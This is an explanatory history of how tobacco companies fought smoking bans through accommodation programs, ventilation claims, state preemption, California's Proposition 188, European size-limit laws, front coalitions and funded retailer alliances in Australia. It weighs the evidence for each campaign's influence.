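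From 2002, the health campaigner Glantz ran advertisements in the restaurant trade press in which respected people from the business endorsed smoke-free restaurants and bars. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights sent people to trade association meetings, and a former restaurant lobbyist used his old contacts. Glantz says in *Archived copy of Tobaccoscam website and ads on smokefree hospitality is available* that he stopped active work on the campaign in 2008 because these efforts had largely neutralized the tobacco industry's influence over the associations. He was judging his own campaign, and the spread of smoke-free laws would have persuaded many owners without the campaign.

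Casinos have been slower to change sides, and they still had allies in New Orleans in 2015. According to *Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana*, Harrah's, which ran the state's only land-based casino, helped found the Freedom to Choose Coalition to oppose a smoke-free ordinance. The coalition also included the Louisiana Restaurant Association, which had helped the tobacco industry resist state laws in the 1980s and 1990s, and a wholesalers' association sponsored by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company. The city still passed the ordinance, which covered both bars and the casino.

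## The accommodation campaign: courtesy, separate sections and ventilation

Restaurant associations that opposed smoking bans needed an alternative to propose, and Philip Morris gave them the idea of accommodation. The company began promoting it to American restaurants in 1989 and spent much of the next decade trying to get it into law around the world.

Other cigarette makers had doubts at first. In the late 1980s the Tobacco Institute considered a plan called "Operation Downunder", under which the companies would accept weak restrictions instead of fighting every one. It rejected the plan, fearing it would draw attention to smoking in public places and make stricter rules harder to oppose. The fear was reasonable, since a company that agrees to a nonsmoking section partly concedes that nonsmokers have a valid complaint. Philip Morris expected restrictions to come anyway and wanted to shape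 them.

### Signs, table cards and ventilation advice

Philip Morris first tried the program in Pittsburgh in June 1989, just after the city had restricted smoking in public places. Participating restaurants displayed a red and green sign resembling a yin-yang symbol, with a lit cigarette in the green half and the words "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome". The new law required an ordinary no-smoking sign in some areas, and the company presented its own sign as an alternative. It also rented 50 billboards and advertised in almost every local publication. About 100 restaurants joined, at a total cost of $2 million to $4 million, or $20,000 to $40,000 per restaurant.

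That is far more than 100 restaurants were worth as allies. Philip Morris was mainly testing whether it could make smoking in public more acceptable, and it judged the test a success. SourceWatch's *Accommodation Program* describes the later national version and dates its start to 1994. The company gave restaurants free signs and table cards and called this a "free customer service program". Its representatives visited owners and spoke at trade shows, where they repeated the company's warnings about lost business. Internally, the company wrote that its ultimate objective was to let its customers keep smoking in restaurants, hotels, bowling centers and shopping malls. The program also promoted smoking lounges in major airports.

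Around 1997 Philip Morris added its Places program. According to SourceWatch's *Places Program*, state captains ran local teams that approached the operators of airports, malls, bowling alleys and casinos. The company chose venues for their influence on whether smoking seemed normal, and tried to sell them ventilation systems. Its Options program, from the late 1990s, gave owners ventilation advice through seminars and a website with a consultants' hotline.

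An owner who had paid for new ventilation had one more reason to oppose a smoking ban, because a ban would make much of the equipment pointless. Philip Morris also hoped to win over the ventilation trade itself. A 1988 strategy paper proposed building a profitable niche in indoor air, so that firms in it would promote the issue for their own commercial reasons and the company would have a constituency it no longer had to pay for. But in 1999 Philip Morris conceded in a plan that heating and ventilation firms still saw no business opportunity in accommodating smokers. Their customers could solve the problem more cheaply by banning smoking.

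### A question of manners

The program's message addressed smoking and nonsmoking customers but left out the staff. Two diners can settle a disagreement over smoke by being polite or changing tables, but a waitress has to go wherever the customers are sitting. Once the debate was about courtesy, a health campaigner who asked for a ban sounded unreasonable. Guy Smith, a Philip Morris vice president, was delighted that the Pittsburgh campaign had hampered the company's opponents "because it is so difficult to criticize".

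Accommodation also gave politicians something to vote for. In 1991 the Tobacco Institute drew up a "model" ordinance for Placer County, northeast of Sacramento, which reserved half of each restaurant for nonsmokers and left workplace rules to employers. Glantz and Balbach note that the ordinance was stricter than two statewide measures that the industry had spent more than $10 million to defeat about a decade earlier. The industry did not intend to make the same concessions in other states. In a memo, the Institute's regional director warned that the model reflected a political environment "unique to this state".

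In other places, restaurant owners proposed "Red Light Green Light" laws, which set minimal restrictions and required a sign outside each venue saying whether it allowed smoking. The laws cost owners very little and let council members say they had acted.

### Taking the decision away from city councils

A weak ordinance in one town did not stop the next town from passing a strong one. In a September 1990 memo, the Tobacco Institute called local government "the gravest threat we face" and complained that the industry could not fight in dozens of places at once. Preemption offered a solution, because a single weak state law could bar every city council in the state from passing stronger rules.

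By the end of 1995, about 1,006 American communities had passed tobacco ordinances, and the industry had promoted preemption bills in 29 states, according to *Preemption in tobacco control*. Legislators introduced 26 such bills in 1996 and passed only two, but a preemptive law stays in force until someone repeals it. The CDC counted 19 states that still preempted local smoking rules in restaurants or some workplaces at the end of 2004, and 12 five years later.

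Preemption does not always favor the tobacco companies. Most health groups supported California's 1994 smoke-free workplace law, although it also limited local authority, because its statewide standard was strong. *Undermining Popular Government* (Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues, 1995) reports that Santa Monica's new city council then dropped a recently passed local ordinance in favor of the state law, so even a good statewide rule can lower protection in towns that had already passed their own.

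### Proposition 188

Philip Morris tried to get the opposite kind of statewide law, with weak rules and broad preemption. The California Assembly passed such a bill 42–34 in June 1993, but a Senate committee killed it in August. In January 1994 the company began gathering signatures for an almost identical initiative, which reached the November ballot as Proposition 188.

The official ballot summary of Proposition 188, *Smoking and Tobacco Products. Local Preemption. Statewide Regulation. Initiative Statute* (1994), described a ban on public smoking "with significant exceptions". Restaurants and employee cafeterias could have smoking sections. People could smoke in private offices, and in conference rooms if the occupants consented. The measure did not regulate bars and exempted gaming clubs, bingo halls and racetracks. The Los Angeles Times' *Ad War Escalates in Battle Over Proposition 188*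 reported that a restaurant could set aside up to 25 percent of its space for a ventilated smoking section.

In exchange, Californians would have lost about 300 local smoking laws and the new smoke-free workplace law. The state's legislative analyst expected public health care costs and tobacco tax revenue to rise, presumably because people would smoke more.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 188*, an editorial against the measure, also objected that the legislature could change it only by a two-thirds vote. But the California legislature normally cannot amend an initiative at all without voter approval, so this clause made Proposition 188 easier to change than most initiatives.

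The campaign committee called itself Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, and its mailings described the measure as "tough but fair". Someone who wanted less smoking in restaurants could easily have signed the petition by mistake. The Secretary of State criticized the signature drive for possibly misrepresenting what the measure would do. The signers of the printed ballot argument in favor were a member of a San Diego tavern and restaurant association, the director of San Francisco's hotel association and the president of a Hispanic chamber of commerce, with no cigarette company among them.

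Cigarette companies paid for almost all of the campaign for Proposition 188. Aguinaga and colleagues put their spending at $18.9 million, or 99.95 percent of the total, while the health groups' opposing coalition raised $1.3 million. The contest was less lopsided than this because the nonprofit Public Media Center budgeted as much as $4 million, mostly from health foundations, for advertisements about who was funding each side. The advertisements named Philip Morris as the main donor in favor and the American Cancer Society as the main donor against. Support for the proposition then fell sharply in the polls. After a complaint to federal regulators, the campaign in favor also had to name Philip Morris in its own advertisements.

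The measure lost in every county, and by 6.0 million votes to 2.5 million overall. The companies had spent about $7.60 for each vote in favor. In an election survey, KFF's *Statewide Surveys of Californians on Public Attitudes* (1994), 77 percent of voters had seen or heard advertisements for the measure, and 85 percent of those knew that tobacco interests had provided the most money. The survey had no question on whether knowing this changed anyone's vote. Together with the fall in the polls, though, the finding suggests that accommodation appealed to voters mainly while they did not know it was the tobacco companies' idea.

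Because the Assembly had already voted on nearly the same text, Aguinaga and colleagues could compare its members' votes with those of their districts. Forty-one members had supported the bill although their constituents went on to reject Proposition 188. They had received an average of $29,588 from the tobacco industry, compared with $6,609 for the 35 members whose votes matched their districts. As with the later votes on bars, some of this gap reflects companies giving to politicians who already agreed with them. Still, the compromise had far more support in the Assembly than among the state's voters.

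### Courtesy of Choice

Abroad, Philip Morris promoted accommodation through the International Hotel Association under the name "Courtesy of Choice". The association introduced the campaign at a congress in Sydney in October 1994. A Philip Morris manager was especially pleased that hoteliers treated it as "a hospitality initiative, not a tobacco program!"

The international program grew from 460 sites in nine countries in 1995 to 8,357 sites in 47 countries in 1999, when it cost $15 million (Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández, 2011, *The so-called "Spanish model"*). That is about $1,800 a site, far less than in Pittsburgh. The sites included restaurants in the Belgian and Dutch parliaments and the European Parliament in Strasbourg, where legislators could see accommodation in practice.

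Philip Morris's own research in 1997 found that about 80 percent of people in four Latin American countries thought secondhand smoke posed a long-term health risk to nonsmokers. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco, which together sold nearly all the region's cigarettes, shared the costs of the accommodation program in some markets. They hired local agencies to recruit hotel and restaurant associations. Engineers from Healthy Buildings International, an industry-financed consulting firm, advised venues on airflow.

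Philip Morris claimed its clearest success in Costa Rica. Legislators had introduced a strong bill in 1992, but the law that passed in 1995 allowed designated smoking areas even in cinemas, museums and medical centers. In 1998 the president of the Congress proposed ending smoking in public places, including restaurants. Philip Morris planned meetings with politicians, briefings by ventilation engineers and a public statement from a well-known hotel or restaurant owner praising Courtesy of Choice. The Congress rejected the bill.

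Afterward, a company report said legislators had decided that Courtesy of Choice was already dealing with the problem. The restaurant association called the result its "great legislative achievement". Each had reason to exaggerate its part, but the company had written its plan before the vote, and the association had fought the bill much as the company hoped. They are therefore more likely to have influenced the result here than in places where the only evidence is their own claim of credit.

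Appeals to courtesy played little part in other defeats of smoking restrictions. In September 1992, before Courtesy of Choice existed, Argentina's Congress passed a law that would have ended smoking in most public places. The president vetoed it within days, after strong lobbying by the industry. Philip Morris then advised on a replacement bill with separate smoking areas, but that bill also failed.

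British American Tobacco later used the same approach in China, where it hoped to train hospitality groups to lobby for self-regulation. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* quotes the company's description of accommodation as a "route to avoid smoking bans".

### The Spanish model

On January 1, 2006, Spain banned smoking in most indoor workplaces but made an exception for bars and restaurants. Owners of venues up to 100 square meters (about 1,080 square feet) could choose whether to allow smoking. Larger venues could have a smoking area only if it was physically separate, had its own ventilation and took up less than 30 percent of the floor. According to *Impact of the Spanish Smoking Law on Exposure to Second-Hand Smoke*, only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the small venues chose to ban smoking.

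Both rules resembled programs Philip Morris had run in Spain. Courtesy of Choice put smokers in separate areas, and "Traditional Hospitality", which the company piloted in 1999, promised more comfort in small bars without separating smokers from nonsmokers. Schneider and colleagues found that Philip Morris had hired a public relations agency to work with the national restaurant federation. The company had also commissioned a study predicting that a proposed bill would cut restaurant revenue by 7 percent.

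Other European governments then adopted size limits of their own. The table gives some of the rules that Schneider and colleagues collected.

| Place and period | Small venues that could allow smoking | Earlier Philip Morris program? |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2006–2010 | Up to 100 m² | Yes |
| Denmark, from 2007 | Up to 40 m² | Yes |
| Austria, from 2008 | One room under 50 m², or under 80 m² if the owner could not legally divide it | No |
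| Most German states, from 2008 | One room under 75 m² | No |
| Greece, 2009–2010 | Up to 70 m² | Yes |
| Netherlands, from 2010 | Up to 70 m², if the owner worked without staff | Yes |

The similarity of these laws does not show that Philip Morris was behind them. The best documented case of company influence in Europe is an earlier one. Philip Morris worked with the Belgian manufacturers' association to help draft a 1993 workplace decree that required smoking policy to rest on "mutual tolerance, respect of individual liberties, and courtesy".

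The evidence for Spain is strong but circumstantial. Philip Morris's papers show that it was working in 1999 to influence future smoking rules, and the law Spain passed in 2005 contained rules much like the company's own. Schneider and colleagues do not show that the company wrote the law's rules.

In Germany, the industry exerted its influence mostly in public. Philip Morris had kept its program out of the country to avoid alienating a well-organized industry association. But in 2007 and 2008, tobacco lobbyists, the liberal party and the hotel and restaurant association publicly campaigned for the Spanish model. In July 2008 the Constitutional Court held that a complete ban would be constitutional, but for the time being it let owners of one-room bars under 75 square meters choose whether to allow smoking, as long as they served no prepared food and kept minors out.

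Austria, Croatia and Switzerland also adopted size limits without the Philip Morris program, and the only evidence linking their limits to it is the resemblance. Politicians could easily think of a size limit without help, because once a law lets a large restaurant build a smoking room, the owner of a one-room bar will complain that the law favors her bigger competitors.

Schneider and colleagues suggest that the program may have left countries more vulnerable to the Spanish model. Five of the nine European countries on their list had taken part in it, but this is weak evidence because the program was running in 47 countries by 1999. In March 2006 Uruguay, one of the 47, became the first country in the Americas to go completely smoke-free. A Uruguayan tobacco company responded with advertisements about "Spain and the freedom to choose".

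The advertisements soon went out of date, because Spain extended its smoking ban to all bars and restaurants in January 2011. *Towards stronger tobacco control policies to curb the smoking epidemic in Spain* lists the few remaining exceptions, such as up to 30 percent of a hotel's rooms.

### What separation and ventilation can do

Philip Morris promised that ventilation would reduce visible smoke and smell, but it was careful not to promise that it would protect anyone's health. Its Options website stated that the program "does not purport to address health effects" of secondhand smoke. Industry research had found that people who could not see or smell smoke felt that they were not breathing it.

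A nonsmoking section in the same room helps only a little, because air moves between tables. The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that separating people within one air space "may reduce, but does not eliminate" nonsmokers' exposure. The Surgeon General's 2006 report concluded the same about ventilation and air cleaning.

The most favorable result for ventilation came from the Black Dog Pub in Toronto, where a system drew air from the nonsmoking area into the smoking area and then outdoors. Roger Jenkins, a chemist long funded by the tobacco industry, found that smoke levels in the nonsmoking area did not differ significantly from those in smoke-free restaurants. The Hotel Association of Canada, which received tobacco money through Courtesy of Choice, sponsored the study. Jenkins and his coauthors did not report particle levels in the smoking area.

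James Repace, a physicist and longtime critic of indoor smoking, measured those levels. He found an average of 199 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter in the smoking area, compared with 22 outdoors. Levels of a group of carcinogens attached to the particles were 19 times higher than outdoors.

Both men's measurements may well be right. One-way airflow could have protected diners in the nonsmoking section, but it did very little for anyone serving drinks in the smoking section. The system cost about $20,000 over a five-year lease, plus the cost of heating the air it expelled.

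Philip Morris had paid $1 million in 1990 to test another system, which blew filtered air in at floor level. An industry assessment concluded that the system left too much nicotine in the air for indoor smoking to be workable. The next year, the company and Burson-Marsteller announced that the concept left only a tenth as much airborne material from smoke as ordinary ventilation did.

ACS CAN (2014), the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, cites studies in which particle levels in bars and restaurants fell by 80 to 90 percent within months of a smoking ban.

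The industry hoped for a ventilation standard that would make bans unnecessary. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a 1991 research plan whose stated aim was to encourage the federal workplace safety agency to adopt such a standard. Tobacco-funded consultants also lobbied ASHRAE, the professional society of American heating and ventilation engineers. ASHRAE's members make their living from ventilation, but its position, renewed in 2023, is that "the only means of avoiding health effects" is to ban smoking in and near buildings, as quoted in the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Ventilation Does Not Protect Nonsmokers*.

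### Was it a fair compromise?

There are better arguments for accommodation than Philip Morris's slogans. Adults disagree about smoke as they do about loud music, and a sign on the door stating the smoking policy lets them choose where to eat. An owner who misjudges what her customers want bears the loss herself. In 1989 a decent nonsmoking section would have improved many restaurants. A compromise may also be easier to enforce than a ban, which California later had trouble enforcing in stand-alone bars.

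This defense works for customers but, like the liberty argument, it fails for staff who need their wages. In Spain, where at least 80 percent of small venues allowed smoking, a bartender who changed jobs would probably have ended up in another smoky bar. Bartenders can do their work in clean air, whereas the dangers people accept for pay in jobs such as mining and fishing are hard to separate from the work.

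The Dutch rule of 2010 met this objection by allowing smoking only in small bars whose owners worked alone, so nobody had to breathe smoke to keep a job there. According to news reports, more than 3,000 of the country's roughly 5,500 bars qualified. The rule gave those owners a reason not to hire anyone and did nothing for their customers' health, but as a compromise between adults it was much fairer than anything Philip Morris had proposed.

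### How long did it delay smoking bans?

Spain's partial law lasted five years, so the accommodation campaign can have delayed a full ban there by at most five years after 2006. The delay may have been shorter, because Spain might not have passed a full ban in 2005 even without the industry's efforts. Ireland had shown in 2004 that a full ban was possible, but few governments had followed it by then.

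The British government adopted a voluntary "Public Places Charter" with the hospitality industry in 1999 and kept it as policy until at least late 2003. Pubs that followed it needed little more than a written smoking policy and a sign at the door. The charter probably delayed England's 2007 smoking ban, perhaps by a year or two, because ministers could say they were already dealing with the problem.

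The delay may have been longest in Costa Rica, which did not adopt a full ban until 2012, more than a decade after its Congress rejected one. However, the industry was also lobbying there in other ways, so the bill might have failed even without Courtesy of Choice. South America as a whole became smoke-free only in December 2020, according to Sebrié, almost 15 years after Uruguay.

Preemption is the easiest part of the campaign to judge, because it made stricter local smoking rules illegal. In the states that kept it through the 1990s and 2000s, some towns almost certainly went years without protections they would otherwise have passed, though nobody knows how many.

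The campaign probably delayed smoking bans by a few years in some other countries, but any worldwide figure would be a guess. A 1995 Philip Morris pamphlet listed Ireland among the countries where Courtesy of Choice was running or planned, yet Ireland was one of the first countries to ban smoking in pubs. In California, the company gained no time from Proposition 188, because the smoke-free workplace law took effect on schedule in January 1995, less than two months after the vote.

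## Get Government Off Our Back and the retailers' alliances

The accommodation campaign still required Philip Morris to talk about smoking. In the 1990s the cigarette companies also funded causes that didn't mention it, such as cutting regulation, lowering taxes and protecting small shops. These causes had far more supporters than smoking did, and people who joined them might never learn that a cigarette company was involved.

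Some smoking groups later took up broader causes. In 1995 the lobbyist Richard Berman used Philip Morris money to start the Guest Choice Network, which opposed smoke-free restaurants. Fallin and colleagues report that it became the Center for Consumer Freedom in 2002 and later fought limits on sugary drinks. When the National Smokers Alliance dissolved, some of its remaining money went to the Center for Individual Freedom, which the alliance's president, Thomas Humber, had founded in 1998.

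### From an advertisement to a coalition

RJ Reynolds went further and built a coalition whose name did not mention smoking. In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug. In April the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed a rule on indoor air in workplaces where smoking was allowed. The company responded in June with a newspaper advertisement showing a man in front of a pickup truck. He said he was one of America's 45 million smokers and added, "I'd like to get the government off my back." The advertisement warned that after cigarettes the government would come for "liquor and fast food and buttermilk".

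*The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) traces the coalition Get Government Off Our Back to this advertisement, which drew attention from other tobacco companies and letters from the public. Several of the letters it cites came from people furious with RJ Reynolds, including a taxpayer who objected to paying for sick smokers' hospital care.

In October the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, which had already organized veterans' groups against the OSHA rule for RJ Reynolds, proposed a coalition that would keep the slogan but leave out smokers. RJ Reynolds funded the coalition, which did not disclose this. Its members endorsed a resolution calling for smaller government and fewer "needless regulations".

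The first 11 members came from North Carolina, and the list made the tobacco industry's involvement easy to guess. The industry belonged to six of the organizations and had given money to two others. By early 1995, a national list of 39 organizations had replaced the original. The tobacco growers were no longer on it, and the new members included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Rifle Association and a legal defense group for home-schooling families.

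At least 18 of the 39 member groups had received tobacco industry money, and three more had split off from groups that had. The other 18 had no known tie to the industry. Apollonio and Bero call the coalition "a pure industry front group", and the industry did create and run it. But many of its members were real organizations with their own reasons to dislike regulation, and some people asked to join without being prompted.

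The coalition named March 1995 "Regulatory Revolt Month" and held rallies in 12 states. RJ Reynolds recruited a Florida state senator to speak at one of them without mentioning tobacco. Through the coalition, the company's lobbyists could approach legislators who might have refused to meet a cigarette company. By August, people from member organizations were signing newspaper opinion pieces that RJ Reynolds had written. At a Dallas convention for supporters of the politician Ross Perot, a tobacco lobbyist spoke for the coalition and called the FDA's plans for tobacco a perfect example of excessive regulation.

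### How much the coalition achieved

Apollonio and Bero judge that the coalition "appears to have been an unqualified success" because it won support from the public and legislators and helped derail both federal proposals. The timeline does not support such a strong claim.

The House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal regulations in February 1995, a month before the rallies. The bill's wording was very close to that of the coalition's resolution, but Apollonio and Bero found no evidence that this was deliberate. Republicans had just won control of Congress on a program that promised less regulation, and lobbyists from regulated industries had written the deregulation section. The coalition was probably responding to existing support for deregulation at least as much as it was creating that support.

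The FDA announced its draft rule on tobacco in August 1995 despite the rallies. The industry sued, and the Supreme Court blocked the agency in 2000.

OSHA's rule is the better case for the coalition's influence, since the agency eventually gave it up. But RJ Reynolds's lobbying papers had almost stopped mentioning the coalition by the beginning of 1996, and OSHA did not withdraw the rule until December 2001, by which time much else had changed, including the president. The agency had also received more than 115,000 comments on the rule, most of which the tobacco industry had solicited. Those comments probably slowed OSHA down, but they came from a much larger effort than the coalition. Apollonio and Bero concede that company documents and press reports leave the coalition's true influence in doubt.

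Get Government Off Our Back kept its sponsor secret much more successfully than the National Smokers Alliance, which *National Journal* connected to its public relations firm within a year. Apollonio and Bero found no press report linking Get Government Off Our Back to RJ Reynolds, and the only earlier exposure they found was an academic paper from 2002.

### Tim Hyde's plan for a movement

The idea behind the coalition was older than the advertisement. In his 1990 memo for RJ Reynolds, Tim Hyde planned to build a movement around "freedom, choice and privacy" through local organizing and through intellectual work in Washington and New York that would give the organizers a theory to use. He wanted it to change how people thought about the role of government, and of big business, in their lives.

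The plan made sense because the company's field coordinators were reporting that smokers only wanted to "gripe". People who cared about liberty in general were easier to organize, and some were already organized.

Citizens for a Sound Economy, the free-market group that also fought the Clinton health plan, was the most useful of these allies. Fallin and colleagues found that tobacco companies, mainly Philip Morris, gave it at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002, about an eighth of what the National Smokers Alliance took in over four years. In the early 1990s, Philip Morris gave Citizens for a Sound Economy $250,000 a year to start six state chapters.

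The group could attack the FDA without mentioning cigarettes. In a draft plan from October 1995, Philip Morris described a "broad non-tobacco-based attack" on the agency's failings, which the company would direct from behind the scenes. That year Citizens for a Sound Economy ran radio advertisements called "Death by Regulation", which blamed the FDA's slow approval of new drugs for needless deaths. Patients waiting for a drug could support this argument, and cigarette makers would also benefit if Congress responded by cutting the agency's powers.

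In 1999 someone at Philip Morris asked whether the group was worth the money. A vice president replied that it had generated several thousand calls to Congress opposing the federal racketeering lawsuit, and had also done lobbying and media work. The group claimed 250,000 members, so perhaps 2 percent of them had called. Congress refused to fund the lawsuit that July, but the government found the money elsewhere and won the case in 2006.

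### The DCI Group and the Tea Party

In 1996 Hyde founded a consulting firm, the DCI Group, with Doug Goodyear, who had helped run Ramhurst, and Tom Synhorst, a former RJ Reynolds field coordinator. *DCI Group*, a profile by DeSmog, a website that tracks opponents of climate policy, lists Verizon and ExxonMobil among the firm's largest lobbying clients. It also cites a Bloomberg investigation of DCI's work for hedge funds, which reported that DCI found ordinary people who agreed with its clients and took them to meet lawmakers, who did not know who was paying.

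DCI worked for clients with little else in common. Goodyear was due to run the 2008 Republican convention but resigned after Newsweek reported that DCI had once represented Burma's military government, according to SourceWatch's *Douglas M. Goodyear*.

Citizens for a Sound Economy split up in 2003 and 2004. Its foundation became Americans for Prosperity, and the rest merged with another group to form FreedomWorks. DCI advised both. In 2009 the two organizations provided training and materials for the first protests of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. They also campaigned against tobacco taxes and smoke-free laws.

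Fallin and colleagues conclude that the Tea Party grew partly out of decades of work by the tobacco industry and other corporate interests and was not purely spontaneous. As evidence, they cite the people and arguments that carried over from that work and a "US Tea Party" website that Citizens for a Sound Economy launched in 2002.

Shared staff and donors show where the organizers trained and who paid them, but not why thousands of people came to the protests. By 2009 the government had bailed out banks and passed a large stimulus package, and Democrats were pushing for health care reform. Fallin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that Koch foundations and other corporate donors supported these groups. The tobacco payments they add up end in 2002. The Tea Party name is also weak evidence of a tobacco connection, because the Boston Tea Party is an obvious symbol for any American tax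 protest.

A 2011 survey is the best evidence that cigarette companies had not manufactured the Tea Party movement. In states without smoke-free laws, 72 percent of people who identified with the Tea Party favored such laws, compared with 75 percent of people who opposed the Tea Party. Twenty years of industry campaigning had apparently not changed Tea Party supporters' views on smoke in restaurants. But the survey also supports a narrower complaint by Fallin and colleagues that the national organizations were fighting smoke-free laws most of their own supporters wanted.

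The companies therefore helped build organizations that later gained a real constituency, though smoking bans were not among that constituency's main grievances.

### The Alliance of Australian Retailers

Shopkeepers had a much more direct interest in cigarettes than home-schooling families did. Australian trade magazines had carried advice for tobacconists on reassuring nervous smokers since the 1950s, according to *10A.5 Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Barnsley and Winstanley, 2019). In 2008 Philip Morris wrote to shopkeepers in New South Wales, in several languages, urging them to lobby against a ban on cigarette displays. Concern about such messages had already led Tasmania, in the late 1990s, to forbid manufacturers and suppliers from giving retailers false information about tobacco laws.

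In 2010 the Australian government announced it would be the first in the world to require plain packaging. The Alliance of Australian Retailers appeared that August, less than three weeks before a federal election. Its spokeswoman, Sheryle Moon, ran the convenience stores' association. According to the International Business Times, she said the alliance represented about 15,000 mostly small businesses with almost 200,000 employees. In its television and newspaper advertisements, worried shopkeepers said plain packaging would not work and asked why the government was doing it.

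The campaign began a few months before the alliance. In May, Chris Argent, Philip Morris's head of corporate affairs in Australia, asked a Melbourne public relations firm, the Civic Group, for a plan. The firm recommended speaking through third parties such as retail groups and making politicians believe that the campaign would "extract a political cost". Argent asked which messages Philip Morris should deliver itself and which it should leave to others, a question the company had been asking since it first planned to speak "as the smoker".

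The three largest tobacco companies funded the alliance. The Otago Daily Times' *Leaks reveal over $6m spent on tobacco front group* reported that on the day the alliance formed, British American Tobacco paid A$2.2 million, Philip Morris A$2.16 million and Imperial A$1.08 million. Together, these payments came to about A$360 for every business the alliance claimed to represent. The companies promised another A$3.74 million for the next phase. Philip Morris also paid the Civic Group a retainer of A$200,000 a month.

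Argent helped run the alliance day to day, including its replies to reporters. The Civic Group's staff complained when Moon agreed to interviews without asking them first. A month after the launch, the alliance had no bank account and had not registered its business name, because nobody had paid the A$83 fee. These details appear in *Removing the emperor's clothes*, a book by Simon Chapman and Becky Freeman, health researchers who campaigned for plain packaging. The unpaid fee makes it very unlikely that shopkeepers were in charge of the alliance.

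Sources disagree about whether the alliance hid its industry ties. Tobacco Tactics' *Alliance of Australian Retailers* says it did not reveal them at the launch, while Chapman and Freeman say it was open about tobacco support from the start. Chapman and Freeman are closer to the truth. Argent confirmed at the time that the industry was backing the campaign, according to the International Business Times' *Philip Morris backs ad blitz against Labor's tobacco packaging plan*. The alliance's website named the three companies within days.

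The companies concealed how much they controlled. Argent and the Civic Group agreed not to disclose exact sums, according to the University of Bath's *Big Tobacco create retail group as a disguise*. The suppliers had planned the campaign before the alliance existed, but a reader of the website would have thought that shopkeepers had only accepted some help from them.

The alliance lost its most important members almost immediately. The supermarket chain Coles, which chaired the board of the convenience stores' association, said it had been misled about the campaign and made the association withdraw. Woolworths, the other big chain, quit the association and asked for its A$15,000 in fees back. Neither chain had much reason to stay, because the alliance was warning that smokers would abandon small shops for supermarkets, which would have benefited them both.

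In September a stranger emailed the public health professor Mike Daube more than 40 pages of the campaign's documents. ABC television also obtained them and broadcast the story on September 10. By early 2011 the alliance listed only three member organizations. Of these, Chapman and Freeman say, only the newsagents' federation represented most of its trade.

The campaign failed to change the policy. The Labor government stayed in office, and Parliament passed the law in 2011. The High Court upheld it in 2012, and plain packs became compulsory that December. In 2018 a World Trade Organization panel dismissed complaints from four countries. The alliance applied to be taken off the companies register in October 2019.

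### What shopkeepers stood to lose

The alliance claimed that plain packs would add as much as 45 seconds to each sale. The figure came from a report by the consultancy Deloitte, which had asked six retailers what they expected. Deloitte put the cost to a convenience store or service station at A$9,000 to A$34,000 a year.

Researchers later sent fieldworkers to 303 shops in four cities to ask for a particular pack and time how long the assistant took to find it. The average was 9.8 seconds in September 2012, before the change, 12.4 seconds in the first two weeks of December, and 10.4 seconds by February. The delay was under three seconds at its worst and had disappeared by the second week.

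*Plain packaging* (Snowdon, 2014), which argues against the policy, cites a 2013 survey in which 78 percent of small retailers reported slower service to smokers. They may well have been describing those first weeks, when staff were also learning to unpack and store boxes that all looked alike. But the timings are much better evidence than recollections, and they do not come close to 45 seconds.

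The alliance also warned that impatient smokers would go to supermarkets. Smokers were already moving there for lower prices, but Scollo, Greenhalgh and Vittiglia (2019), in *11A.3 Analysis of major industry arguments against plain packaging*, report no sign that the trend sped up after the change.

The real risk to shopkeepers was that plain packaging would work and they would sell fewer cigarettes. Britain's Tobacco Retailers Alliance, which manufacturers fund through their trade association, told its 26,000 members that tobacco made up about a third of turnover for many of them, according to *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'*. The Australian alliance could not easily argue that shops would lose sales this way, because its advertisements said plain packaging would not affect smoking. The loss would have been gradual, and people who quit smoking spend the money on other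 things, sometimes in the same shop.

The manufacturers had more to lose than the shopkeepers, who also earned more on some brands than on others but had other goods to sell, such as milk and newspapers. In a British American Tobacco training video from 2001, an executive said the company had to sell five packs of a budget brand to earn what it made on one premium pack. If all packs looked alike, smokers might stop paying extra for premium brands, and profits would fall even if nobody quit.

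The manufacturers' pricing may have hurt small shops more than the new packs did. Between August 2011 and February 2013, the companies raised their share of the price of a pack of 25 by A$1.75, while excise duty rose by 24 cents. Higher prices gave smokers another reason to look for discounts at supermarkets.

### Retailers and the vaping laws

From October 2021, Australians needed a prescription to buy vapes containing nicotine, and ordinary shops could legally sell only nicotine-free ones. Retailers who wanted to sell nicotine vapes therefore had a new commercial reason to seek a change in the law.

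From 2019, Philip Morris again funded retailers through an intermediary, sending money to the Australian Retailers Association through Burson Cohn & Wolfe, the successor to the firm that had organized the National Smokers Alliance. Chenoweth (2021), in *Australian Retailers Association cancels secret tobacco contract*, reported that the association signed a six-month contract worth A$250,000 in February 2020 to lobby for legal e-cigarettes. The arrangement followed growing unease on its board about taking tobacco money. The association also set up a vaping industry group, which helped bring about a Senate inquiry.

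Paul Zahra, who became chief executive that year, was shocked to learn where the money came from. In August 2020 the association canceled the contract's renewal and closed the vaping group. Zahra said that promoting vaping was not in the interests of retail as a whole. The association did fine without the campaign, which suggests that vaping never mattered much to most of its members.

It mattered more to convenience stores. Days later a smaller group, the National Retail Association, took up the cause through a committee led by Jeff Rogut, who used to head the convenience stores' association. Rogut had claimed in 2013 that shop staff were handing smokers the wrong plain pack 59 percent of the time.

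In May 2023 the government announced that it would ban ordinary shops from selling vapes. British American Tobacco immediately launched Responsible Vaping Australia, which claimed to represent vape retailers. *New image, same tactics* (Watts, Rose and colleagues, 2024) found that the group ran social media advertisements aimed at young adults interested in pubs and nightclubs, without disclosing the company's role. The convenience stores' association and a grocers' association refused to tell a Senate inquiry how much tobacco and vaping money they received. Parliament passed the law in June 2024, and since that October only pharmacies have been allowed to sell vapes.

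The convenience stores probably would have opposed this law even without tobacco money, since it took away a product they sold, whereas the alliance had no such direct stake in the color of a cigarette pack.

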